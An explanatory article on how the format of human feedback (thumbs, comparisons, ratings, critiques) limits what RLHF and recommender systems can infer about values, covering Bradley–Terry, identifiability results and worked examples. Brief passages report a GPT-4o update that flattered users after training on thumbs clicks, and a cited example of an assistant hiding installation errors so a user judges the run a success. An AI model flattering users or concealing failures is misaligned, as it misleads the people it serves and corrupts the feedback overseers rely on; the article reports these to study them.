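# How the format of human feedback limits what a learning system can infer about people's values

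## The four feedback formats and how a learner reads them

Developers train chatbots and recommender systems partly on human feedback. People judge outputs, and a learning algorithm uses many of these judgements to estimate what people value. The *feedback format* is the set of messages a person may send about an output. It might be a pair of thumb buttons, a choice between two answers, a numbered scale or an empty text box. Each format lets people express some judgements but not others. For example, someone with only two thumb buttons can't report that two answers are both fine but the first is better.

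Suppose an adult asks a chatbot, "I took ibuprofen and my head still hurts. Can I take paracetamol too?" The chatbot produces three answers. Answer A is "yes" with the maximum daily dose of each drug. Answer B is just "yes". Answer C is advice to double the ibuprofen instead. A nurse reviewing the answers could give feedback in any of four formats.

| Format | What the nurse sends |
|---|---|
| Approval | A: thumbs up. B: thumbs up. C: thumbs down. |
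| Comparison or ranking | A is better than B, and B is better than C. |
| Rating, from 1 to 7 | A: 7. B: 6. C: 1. |
| Critique | "B is right but needs the daily limits. C could cause an overdose. Take out the advice to double up." |

An *approval label* is a yes-or-no verdict on a single output. A *comparison* is a judgment of which of two outputs is better, and a *ranking* orders three or more. A *rating* is a score for a single output on a numbered scale. A *critique* is free text about what is good or bad in an output, and sometimes how to fix it.

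Comparisons come in several versions. A *forced choice* does not allow a tie, an abstention or "cannot say"; a *graded comparison* also records how much better the winner is. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training language models, shows two interfaces. An early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, had a tie button, while Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so every rater had to lean one way. An option to reject both answers is rarer. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that most of those collecting comparisons left it out. A forced choice would still produce a winner if both answers on the nurse's screen recommended a double dose.

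### Order and size

*Utility* is a number that represents how much a person values an outcome. Suppose the nurse's utilities are 10 for answer A, 9 for B and −50 for C. A second nurse has seen patients take a bare yes as permission to swallow any amount, so her utilities are 10, −49 and −50. Both nurses rank the answers A, B, C. Their rankings give only the order of the answers, which is *ordinal* information. The nurses differ in *cardinal* information, which is how much better one outcome is than another.

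The difference matters when a system has to weigh risks. Suppose one chatbot always gives answer B, and a second gives A nine times in ten and C the tenth time. The second chatbot has an average utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4 for either nurse. Although the nurses rank the three answers identically, the first should prefer the chatbot that always gives B, which is worth 9 to her, while the second should prefer the other chatbot, because B is worth −49 to her.

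John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave a formal basis for summarising a person's wants with one number in this way. They proved in 1947 that if someone's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, such as never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, a single utility function can represent those preferences. Lambert argues that the people who label chatbot answers satisfy almost none of the axioms, because their preferences change as they work and depend on how the interface frames the question. Utility is best treated as an idealisation that makes the limits of each format easy to state.

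The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) classifies comparisons and rankings as ordinal feedback and ratings as cardinal feedback. But a rating carries cardinal information only if the rater treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 6 to 7, and according to the survey, people use scales inconsistently. The scale also has a floor, so an answer worth −50 and an answer worth −500 both get a 1.

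### From comparisons to a trained system

A learner that receives comparisons needs a rule for turning them into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person will choose answer $y_1$ over answer $y_2$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

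Here $x$ is the prompt, $\succ$ means "wins over", and $r(x,y)$ is the utility of answer $y$ to that prompt. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. Equal utilities give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The learner infers in the other direction, from choices to utilities, so if people choose A over B in 73 comparisons out of 100, it estimates a gap of about 1.

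The formula uses only the gap between two utilities, so adding 100 to every utility changes none of the probabilities. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) therefore point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparisons make only differences in utility *identifiable*, meaning that unlimited data would fix their values. The learner infers the size of a difference from how often people waver. If a nurse and her colleague both pick A over B every time, the gap that best fits each one's answers is infinite, even if one of them sees a difference of 1 and the other a difference of 59. The Bradley–Terry model thus yields cardinal information from comparisons only on the assumption that people are less consistent when the gap is smaller, to exactly the degree that the logistic curve prescribes.

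*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) usually relies on this formula. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), when they turned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers contractors had written, then took three steps.

1. **Collect labels.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so a ranking of nine supplies 36.
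2. **Fit a reward model.** A *reward model* is a learned function that scores outputs and stands in for the person's utility during training. The team adjusted theirs to make the contractors' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. In symbols, they minimised the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser.
3. **Train against it.** The chatbot answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

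The third step includes a brake. In its standard form, the algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts and answers, $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before the step began. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two differ in the answers they tend to give, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it the chatbot can drift towards odd answers that the reward model scores far too high.

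The rankings did not fix the zero point of the scores, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose one. They shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. They could not have learned from the rankings whether an answer at that level was good enough to give to a patient.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. DPO adjusts the chatbot directly until its own probabilities predict people's choices. It keeps the comparisons and the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces $r(x,y)$ with $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which measures how much more likely training has made an answer.

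The simplest way to learn from ratings is to train the reward model to predict the scores. With approval labels, it can predict the probability of a thumbs up. A critique contains no number to predict, so the learner has to use it differently. The method in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives a language model the original answer and the person's comment, samples several revisions, picks the one that best incorporates the comment, and trains on the chosen revisions. This works only if the model can interpret the comment. On a test task of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model of the time succeeded in 38.5% of cases and the smallest in 1.0%.

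Recommender systems use ratings and clicks. A film service that collects star ratings stores them in a huge, mostly empty table with a row for each user and a column for each film. A standard method assigns every user and every film a short list of numbers, then adjusts the lists until multiplying a user's list by a film's list, entry by entry, and adding up the products reproduces the known ratings. The same calculation predicts the missing ratings. Clicks are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. A user who clicks on the third film listed has, in a sense, chosen it over the first two, but may have clicked out of curiosity and given up after five minutes. If a user doesn't click on a film, they may dislike it or may never have noticed it. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* classes such behaviour as implicit feedback, because the user never set out to judge anything.

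### Three sources of error

A learner can end up with the wrong utilities because it has too few labels, a problem that more data is enough to fix. If people are about evenly split between A and B, chance typically moves the observed share who prefer A by 5 percentage points in a sample of 100 comparisons, but by only half a point in a sample of 10,000.

The second source is *annotator noise*, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question that reflects no change in what they value. More labels help here too, if the learner has the right model of the mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the modern form of RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, assumed that raters answered at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better choice. If careful raters would choose A over C 99% of the time,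 the true gap under Bradley–Terry is 4.6. If 10% of the answers are random, the observed share falls to about 94%, and a learner that doesn't account for this estimates a gap of 2.8. More labels then reduce the uncertainty around 2.8 without correcting the error.

Some bad labels are deliberate. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, interviewed a contractor for various AI companies who admitted to sometimes choosing at random and sometimes picking the worst answer on purpose. Averaging can deal with the random choices, but the deliberate ones push the estimate in the wrong direction.

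The third source of error is the format itself, and more data does not reduce it. If both nurses answer without mistakes, a million rankings from each will all be A, B, C, and the learner still can't tell which nurse would accept the bare yes. The only remedy is to ask a different question, for example by adding thumb buttons, since the second nurse would give B a thumbs down.

Developers can also introduce this error after collecting the feedback. According to Lambert, almost everyone who trains on graded comparisons first reduces them to "chosen" and "rejected". A rater may have marked A as much better than C and only slightly better than B, but the reward model then receives both judgments as identical wins for A. Whether feedback was adequate therefore depends on the format that reaches the learner.

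### Why comparisons became the usual format

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their raters watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and took three to five seconds to judge each pair. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

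The team also compared the formats using a computer in place of the human rater, which supplied either exact scores or comparisons derived from them. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks. The researchers attributed this to rewards that varied widely in scale, which made exact scores hard to predict. Neither format was consistently better on the Atari games. Because the computer made no mistakes, these results are not evidence about how consistent human raters are. Kirk and colleagues also cite two early language-processing studies, from 2017 and 2018, that found cardinal feedback more useful than comparisons.

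InstructGPT applied the format to general-purpose chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues also collected other labels, including quality scores from 1 to 7 and yes-or-no labels for problems such as invented facts, but they used these to evaluate answers and trained the reward model on rankings. Contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. After that success, there was little pressure to reconsider the format.

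Comparisons were still the most common feedback format in RLHF in August 2026, according to *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* reported in June 2026 that an Anthropic project to improve its coding tool Claude Code paid about 1,000 software engineers $280 per task to choose between code from two models, with each task taking roughly an hour. Anthropic also states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include material from users' feedback and bug reports.

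OpenAI mixes formats more visibly. Cox reports that its contractors rate and critique ChatGPT's responses and check them for flattery. In April 2025 the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a combination of changes. It lists the thumbs data as a likely contributor because users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer.

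## First decide what must be recovered

The nurses' shared ranking of the three answers is enough to pick the best answer, but not to choose between a consistent chatbot and one that occasionally gives dangerous advice. Whether a format is adequate therefore depends on the decision the learner has to make. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general test for this. The test concerns *utility functions*, which assign a utility to every outcome.

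Suppose a traveller asks an automated assistant to book her train to a wedding. The trip can end in three ways, lettered here from worst to best:

- **A:** she misses the wedding altogether (utility 0).
- **B:** she misses the ceremony but arrives for the dinner (utility *b*, somewhere between 0 and 1).
- **C:** she arrives in time for the ceremony (utility 1).

The 0 and the 1 are only a choice of units, like calling the freezing point of water 0 and its boiling point 100. The assistant can book a slow direct train, which always leads to B, or a faster route with a tight connection. Half the time she makes the connection and gets C. Otherwise she spends the night at the junction and gets A. The fast route has an average utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the direct train is better only if *b* exceeds 0.5.

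If the traveller ranks the three outcomes without mistakes, her answer is C, B, A whatever the value of *b*. She should take the fast route if *b* = 0.1, because the dinner is little consolation, and the direct train if *b* = 0.9, but the assistant receives the same ranking in both cases.

### The test

Write $f(u)$ for all the feedback that a person with utility function $u$ would give if the learner could collect unlimited data, and $g(u)$ for the decision that is best for that person. The format is sufficient for the task if, for every pair of utility functions $u_1$ and $u_2$,

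$$f(u_1) = f(u_2) \;\Longrightarrow\; g(u_1) = g(u_2)$$

Any two utility functions that produce the same feedback must also lead to the same decision. The learner can then use any function that fits the feedback, because all of them lead to the right booking.

An *invariance* of a format is a change to the utility function that does not affect the feedback. Moving *b* from 0.1 to 0.9 is an invariance of the noiseless ranking. When utility functions differ only by such changes, the learner cannot tell which is the true one. A task's *tolerance of ambiguity* is the set of changes to the utility function that do not affect the decision. The booking tolerates a change in *b* from 0.6 to 0.9, but not from 0.1 to 0.9. A format passes the test when the task tolerates all of the format's invariances.

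The ranking would be enough if the assistant could simply choose among the three outcomes, since C is at the top, but it isn't enough for the booking. Booking well at any odds is harder still. If the railway starts holding the connecting train and the traveller catches it 80% of the time, the direct train is better only if *b* exceeds 0.8. An assistant that has to book well under every possible timetable needs to know the value of *b*.

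Skalse and colleagues prove that anything a learner computes from a data source inherits all of that source's invariances, so clever processing of the feedback does not help. A reward model trained on the traveller's ranking may well output 0.9 for the dinner, but the developer learns nothing about her from that number, because it comes from the training procedure. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary function that fits the feedback and proceed as if it were the true one.

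### What each format would settle

Suppose that *b* is in fact 0.9, so the direct train is the right booking.

| Format | What the traveller sends | Values of *b* that fit | Enough to book? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless ranking | C above B above A | Any between 0 and 1 | No |
| Approval, threshold unknown | A: thumbs down. B and C: thumbs up. | Any above 0 | No |
| Five-point scale, known equal steps | A: 1. B: 5. C: 5. | 0.875 or more | Yes |
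| Exact number | B: 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes, at any odds |
| Critique | "Dinner is nearly as good. Don't risk my missing everything." | Close to 1 | Yes, if the learner understands it |

An approval label shows that the traveller values an outcome above some threshold. Her thumbs up for the dinner fits both a *b* of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.6 and a *b* of 0.1 with a threshold of 0.05. If the learner knew that her threshold was 0.5, that one click would be enough for it to choose the train.

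On the five-point scale, she gives A a 1 and C a 5, so each step is worth 0.25, and she rounds *b* to the nearest step. A score of 4 or 5 for the dinner means that *b* is at least 0.625 and she should take the direct train. A score of 1 or 2 means that *b* is at most 0.375 and she should take the fast route. A score of 3 doesn't determine which she should take, because she would give it both at *b* = 0.4 and at *b* = 0.6, so strictly speaking the scale fails the test.

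But a wrong booking after a score of 3 loses very little utility. Lazzati and Metelli criticise the test, which gives only a pass or a fail, for ignoring this. They add that the condition is hard to check except in simple cases, and propose measuring the worst-case loss instead. For each available decision, the learner considers every utility function that fits the feedback and finds the one under which that decision loses most. It then takes the decision whose worst loss is smallest. Compared with the better train, either train loses at most 0.125 after a score of 3, but could lose nearly 0.5 after a ranking. A developer can compare these figures with the loss that is acceptable in the application.

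The exact number lets the assistant choose at any odds, provided that the traveller knows it and reports it on a scale where A is 0 and C is 1. How much a critique helps depends on what she writes. "I'd rather see the ceremony" adds nothing to the ranking. The comment in the table is enough to choose between these two trains, but if the connection became 95% reliable, the assistant would have to ask again, because "nearly as good" could mean 0.9 or 0.97.

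### How inconsistent choices reveal size

A traveller who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the outcomes, but one who sometimes chooses the worse outcome can reveal more if she does so more often when the outcomes are close in value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with *b* = 0.9, she chooses dinner over missing the wedding 71% of the time and the ceremony over dinner 52% of the time. With *b* = 0.1, the two percentages swap. The ranking is the same in both cases, but the different frequencies let the learner tell the two values of *b* apart.

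Lang, Foote and colleagues explain in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) why this works in general. The logistic curve gives a different probability for each difference in utility, so the learner can work out the differences from the choice probabilities. From the differences it can reconstruct every utility up to an added constant, which never changes which decision is best. Economists use the same relation in models of repeated choice, where the logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities equals the difference in value between the two options (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

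The learner need not know in advance how consistent the traveller is. Let $c$ stand for her consistency, so that a larger $c$ means fewer mistakes. Then

$$\log\frac{P(B \succ A)}{P(A \succ B)} = c\,b, \qquad \log\frac{P(C \succ B)}{P(B \succ C)} = c\,(1-b)$$

Dividing the first quantity by the sum of the two gives *b* for any value of $c$. For example, if $c$ is 3, the frequencies rise to 94% and 57%, the two logarithms are 2.7 and 0.3, and 2.7 / (2.7 + 0.3) is again 0.9.

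The calculation requires $c$ to be the same for both pairs. It also requires people to make some mistakes, but few would choose to miss a wedding altogether. As $c$ grows, both frequencies approach 100% and the data again give only a ranking. Real choice frequencies also reflect attention and habit, which comparisons alone cannot separate from utility, according to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026).

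Comparisons also have to connect the outcomes. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that the Bradley–Terry model fixes utilities only among items linked by a chain of comparisons. If people compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the learner cannot rank poems against recipes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same limit for DPO.

People also judge what they can see. In an example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant's software installation fails, and the assistant hides the error messages. A user who sees no errors may assume the installation succeeded and prefer this run to one where the errors were visible. Her choices then reveal how much she values what she believes happened. Lang and colleagues prove that even a learner with a correct model of her beliefs may face ambiguity that no amount of further feedback can remove.

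### The theorems for whole courses of action

Skalse and colleagues worked out the invariances of comparisons in a more general setting. An agent moves through a series of states and earns a reward at each step. The utility of a course of action is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less. People compare complete courses of action or fragments of them. Noisy comparisons follow the Boltzmann model, which is the Bradley–Terry model with a consistency parameter like $c$. The learner knows the value of this parameter.

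With unlimited noisy comparisons of all possible fragments, the learner can recover the exact reward of every step that could occur. It can even recover the zero point, because some of the comparisons are between a single step and an empty fragment, which is worth 0. If people compare only complete courses, the learner can recover the utilities of the courses up to a constant, but not fully how each utility divides among the steps. For example, it could credit the traveller's assistant for boarding the train and deduct the same amount on arrival, leaving the course's total unchanged.

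Noiseless comparisons never determine the scale of the rewards, and in some environments they determine only the order of the steps and whether each is better or worse than nothing. Skalse and colleagues draw the paradoxical conclusion that noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, since the learner has to see the same pair many times to measure how often each side wins.

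The loss matters when chance affects the outcome. Skalse and colleagues show that most of the data sources they studied are enough to find the best way of acting in a fixed environment. Noiseless comparisons are an exception. They give only the order of preference, which is not enough in some stochastic environments, where the same action can have different results. The wedding trip is one such environment. If every train ran as planned, each booking would lead to one known outcome, and the assistant could choose the booking with the highest-ranked outcome.

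RLHF requires information about the size of utility differences even when nothing in the environment is random. Under its standard objective, with a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best chatbot multiplies the initial odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in utility. If two answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.5, a difference of 1 makes the better answer about 7 times as likely and a difference of 2 makes it about 55 times as likely, although the ranking is the same in both cases.

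Feedback from one environment may also be insufficient in another. Suppose the assistant only watches which trains the traveller books and never asks about outcomes. While the connection works half the time, the most it can learn about the fast route is its average utility, 0.5. That average fits the true utilities, 0 for missing the wedding and 1 for seeing the ceremony, but it also fits the reverse. If the connection becomes 90% reliable, the route is worth 0.9 under the true utilities and 0.1 under the reversed ones. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the learned rewards can imply almost anything wherever the odds have changed.

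All these theorems assume that the learner has the right model of how people turn values into answers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that any such model will be wrong to some degree, and analyses how much error the standard ones can tolerate when a learner infers values from behaviour. Learning the model from the same behaviour does not solve the problem. The paper cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner looking for the simplest joint explanation of values and behaviour can still arrive at an absurd one. For instance, the traveller's bookings fit the theory that she wants to miss the wedding and always does the opposite of what she wants.

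### Choices between gambles

A learner can measure *b* without relying on mistakes by asking about gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces the method to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to von Neumann and Morgenstern. The learner offers the traveller a choice between the dinner for certain and a gamble that gives her the ceremony with probability $p$ and a missed wedding otherwise. The gamble is worth $p$, so she is indifferent when $p$ equals *b*.

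She doesn't have to name the number. If she prefers the dinner at $p$ = 0.5, the learner tries 0.75, then 0.875, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten consistent answers locate *b* to within about a thousandth. The first answer alone is enough to decide the original booking, because it is the same choice the assistant faces.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that choices between gambles determine a utility function up to an added constant and a positive multiplier. If the learner sets A at 1 and C at 5 instead of 0 and 1, moving B from 0.9 to 4.6 keeps every choice between gambles the same. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to choices between gambles over courses of action. Utilities known to this degree are enough for any decision one person makes by comparing average utilities.

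It is not enough for decisions that weigh one person against another. Two guests may both have a *b* of 0.9, even though one would be heartbroken to miss the wedding and the other only mildly sorry. If the fast train has one seat left, their choices between gambles do not show which of them would benefit more from the seat.

The method also assumes that people evaluate gambles by their average utility, and many don't. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many of the same people choose the chance of $2,500. No utility function fits both choices, because the first implies that 0.34 × *u*($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × *u*($2,500)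 + 0.01 × *u*($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. A traveller who likes certainty for its own sake may likewise seem to have one value of *b* when the learner compares the dinner with a gamble and another when both options are gambles.

### Combining formats with different blind spots

On the five-point scale, the traveller with *b* = 0.9 gives both the dinner and the ceremony a 5, so the learner can't tell which she prefers. Her ranking shows that she prefers the ceremony, but it would be the same if *b* were 0.1. Skalse and colleagues call two data sources *incomparable* when each distinguishes between some utility functions that the other does not. They prove that combining incomparable sources always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. Here, *b* must be at least 0.875 to fit the score and below 1 to fit the ranking.

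Lazzati and Metelli describe the same operation as an intersection. The learner keeps only the utility functions compatible with every piece of feedback, so more feedback can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

A smaller set may still be too large for the task. If the traveller adds thumbs ratings with an unknown threshold to her ranking, *b* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.9 are both still possible. Skalse and colleagues also found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, and suggested collecting data from several environments instead. For example, the traveller's choices between trains with 50%, 80% and 95% reliable connections would narrow the range of possible *b*. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so a developer cannot use it to decide how to divide a labelling budget between formats.

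*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) models each answer as having an average utility and a spread around that average. Comparisons alone cannot identify both, since doubling all the averages and spreads leaves every choice probability unchanged. The paper therefore adds a second format, which asks whether each answer exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 16% of the time. On a bell curve, those shares put the thresholds one standard deviation below and above the average, so the average is 0.5 and the spread is 0.5. With unlimited data, the threshold labels would be enough without the comparisons, so the two formats are not incomparable in the sense of the theorem.

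### If values are not a single utility function

Everything so far assumes that the traveller has a *b*. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that a utility function is at best an approximation to what people value. They give the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think that neither option is better, but also that they are not equally good. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary abroad would make her prefer to emigrate, and it may well not do so. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and cite experiments that found such gaps.

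They also argue that people construct preferences from reasons, which a utility leaves out. The traveller may value the dinner because her grandmother will be there. If her grandmother cancels, a learner that has inferred only *b* = 0.9 will book the wrong train. They propose that AI systems instead follow norms that suit their role and that the people affected have agreed on. A norm for booking assistants might forbid risking a missed wedding without asking first, whatever the value of *b*.

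Comparisons may be a poor way to discover the separate objectives people care about. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) shows that comparisons cannot identify these objectives individually. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets fit the same choices.

The usual reply is that the assistant must still book one of the trains, and that any rule for choosing implies a trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to make decisions when a person's values fit a set of utility functions. Suppose the traveller's values leave *b* anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Under a cautious rule, the assistant compares the worst cases, 0.3 for the direct train and 0.5 for the fast route, and books the fast route. Under a rule that gives more weight to the best case than to the worst, it books the direct train. In both cases,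 the trade-off comes from the rule, because the traveller has not made one.

The problem also arises with strict norms. The encyclopedia discusses a prohibition on killing an innocent person, whatever else is at stake. Many acts carry some tiny chance of killing someone, so anyone who applies the prohibition has to decide how small a chance is acceptable.

The reply succeeds as a defence of the test, which requires only that the same feedback always lead to the same decision. $u$ can stand for a set of utility functions or a list of norms as well as for a single function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of the reply. They consider reward learning suitable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values, and their model of human decisions includes a stage at which people make these trade-offs where they can.

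Their objection does change what a learner may need to recover. If the right response to a preferential gap is to ask the person or leave the choice to her, the learner has to detect the gap. A forced choice between the two countries would hide it, because the learner would record a preference whichever country she picked.

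## Thumbs up or thumbs down: approval labels

A person who gives an approval label has to decide what counts as good enough, but the learning system receives only the label, not the standard she used.

### The threshold model

Suppose each person has a threshold, $t$, and gives an output of utility $u$ a thumbs up when

$$u + \varepsilon \ge t$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is annotator noise, a random amount that changes each time she judges. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, then

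$$P(\text{thumbs up}) = \sigma(u - t)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the threshold in place of a rival output.

Suppose a chatbot gives two cooks the same recipe. The strict cook values it at 5 and has an approval threshold of 4. The lenient cook values it at 1 and has a threshold of 0. Each gives a thumbs up with probability σ(1), or 73%, so a million labels from each would look the same. If both cooks valued the recipe at 3, the strict one would approve 27% of the time and the lenient one 95%. A learner that ignored thresholds would conclude that the lenient cook liked the recipe far more.

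What the learner can recover depends on what it knows about the threshold. The middle column below applies if the learner also knows the noise distribution.

| What the learner knows about the threshold | Unlimited noisy labels reveal | Noiseless labels reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Its value | The utility of every output | Which outputs are above it |
| Only that it is constant | Differences in utility between outputs | A split into two groups |
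| Only that it is constant within each prompt | Differences between answers to the same prompt | A split for each prompt |
| Its value each time, because the developer varies it | The utility of every output | Utility to within the spacing of the thresholds |

A constant threshold cancels out when we subtract the value of one output from that of another. If the strict cook approves of one recipe 73% of the time and another 27% of the time, the first is worth 2 more to her, whatever her threshold is. Noisy comparisons would give the same number. But approval labels can also link outputs that nobody compares. Someone's approval rates put poems and recipes on a single scale if she applies the same standard to both, but not if she expects less of poems.

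In the traveller's choices between gambles, the developer varies the threshold. "Would you take the dinner over a chance $p$ of the ceremony?" is an approval question with threshold $p$. If the assistant draws $p$ at random between 0 and 1, a traveller who values the dinner at 0.9 says yes to 90% of the questions, even if there is no noise in the answers. Engineers call this deliberate variation *dither*, and *Matrix Completion from One-Bit Dither Samples* (2023) applies it to tables of yes-or-no data.

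### Recovering a table of preferences

Almost nobody rates the same film a hundred times, so a film service can't measure each user's approval rates directly. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) worked out in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* when the service can still recover the preferences. The preferences form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, where each entry is the user's utility for the film minus her threshold. The learner observes only whether some of the entries are positive or negative. Like the standard method for star ratings, it assumes that a short list of numbers for each user and each film nearly reproduces the table.

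Without noise, a system can't infer from thumbs how strongly users like or dislike films, even if every user labels every film and each user and film is described by a single number. For example, if Ann's number is 1, Ben's is −2, and two films have the numbers 3 and −1, multiplying them gives Ann entries of 3 and −1, and Ben −6 and 2. If the films' numbers were 0.1 and −50 instead, Ann's entries would be 0.1 and −50, and Ben's −0.2 and 100, but every thumb would stay the same because the signs wouldn't change.

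As with comparisons, noise makes the problem solvable, because users waver more over films close to their threshold. Each user labels a film only once, but users with similar tastes provide something like repeated trials. Davenport and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\text{average squared error} \le C\sqrt{\frac{r(d_1+d_2)}{n}}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the numbers of users and films, $r$ is roughly the length of the lists, and $n$ is the number of labels, which must be large enough. Four times as many labels halve the bound. When the noise is about as large as the preferences themselves, thumbs are nearly as informative as exact but noisy scores. When preferences are much stronger than the noise, people hardly ever waver, and $C$ grows roughly exponentially with the largest entry.

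The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the learner knows the distribution of the noise. Suppose users like Ann approve of one film 84% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. If the noise follows a bell curve, the second film is about three times as far above the threshold as the first. If the noise is logistic, it is about four times as far. The labels are consistent with both distributions. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees a random selection of entries. Even when all of this holds, the table contains only margins above each user's threshold, so the learner still can't tell the two cooks apart.

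Davenport and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 star ratings from the film site MovieLens. They turned each rating into a yes or no according to whether it was above the overall average of about 3.5, trained on 95,000 of them and predicted the other 5,000. The method was right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for a standard method trained on the original stars. They suggest that the standard method did worse because it treated 5 stars as an exact value, when a user may like a film much more than the top of the scale can express. The result is better evidence about how to model ratings than about which buttons to offer users. The researchers set one threshold for everyone. They also tested only yes-or-no predictions, which did not show whether the method had correctly recovered how much users liked each film.

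### Who clicks, and what silence means

Users of real products choose whether to give feedback. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users are satisfied with an answer. If 1% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones rate it, the developer receives 9 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, an approval rate of 31% for an answer that 90% of users liked. Having more users would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 90%. To correct it, the developer has to find out how likely each group is to leave a rating, for example by asking a random sample of users to rate the answer.

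People vary a lot in how often they click feedback buttons. In a survey of ChatGPT users, *Constraining Participation* (2024) found that 76% of 526 respondents had used the thumbs up or down and 29% had written open-text feedback. About half of those who used the thumbs said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. By contrast, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found in logs from Meta's chatbot that only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages receive a "Love", a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message. These hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often mark a friendly goodbye.

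The other 99.9% of messages get no heart, and the developer has to decide what that means. The user may have disliked the answer, found it adequate, or closed the app. Han and colleagues labelled every message without a heart 0. Their reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of harmful requests, because users rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

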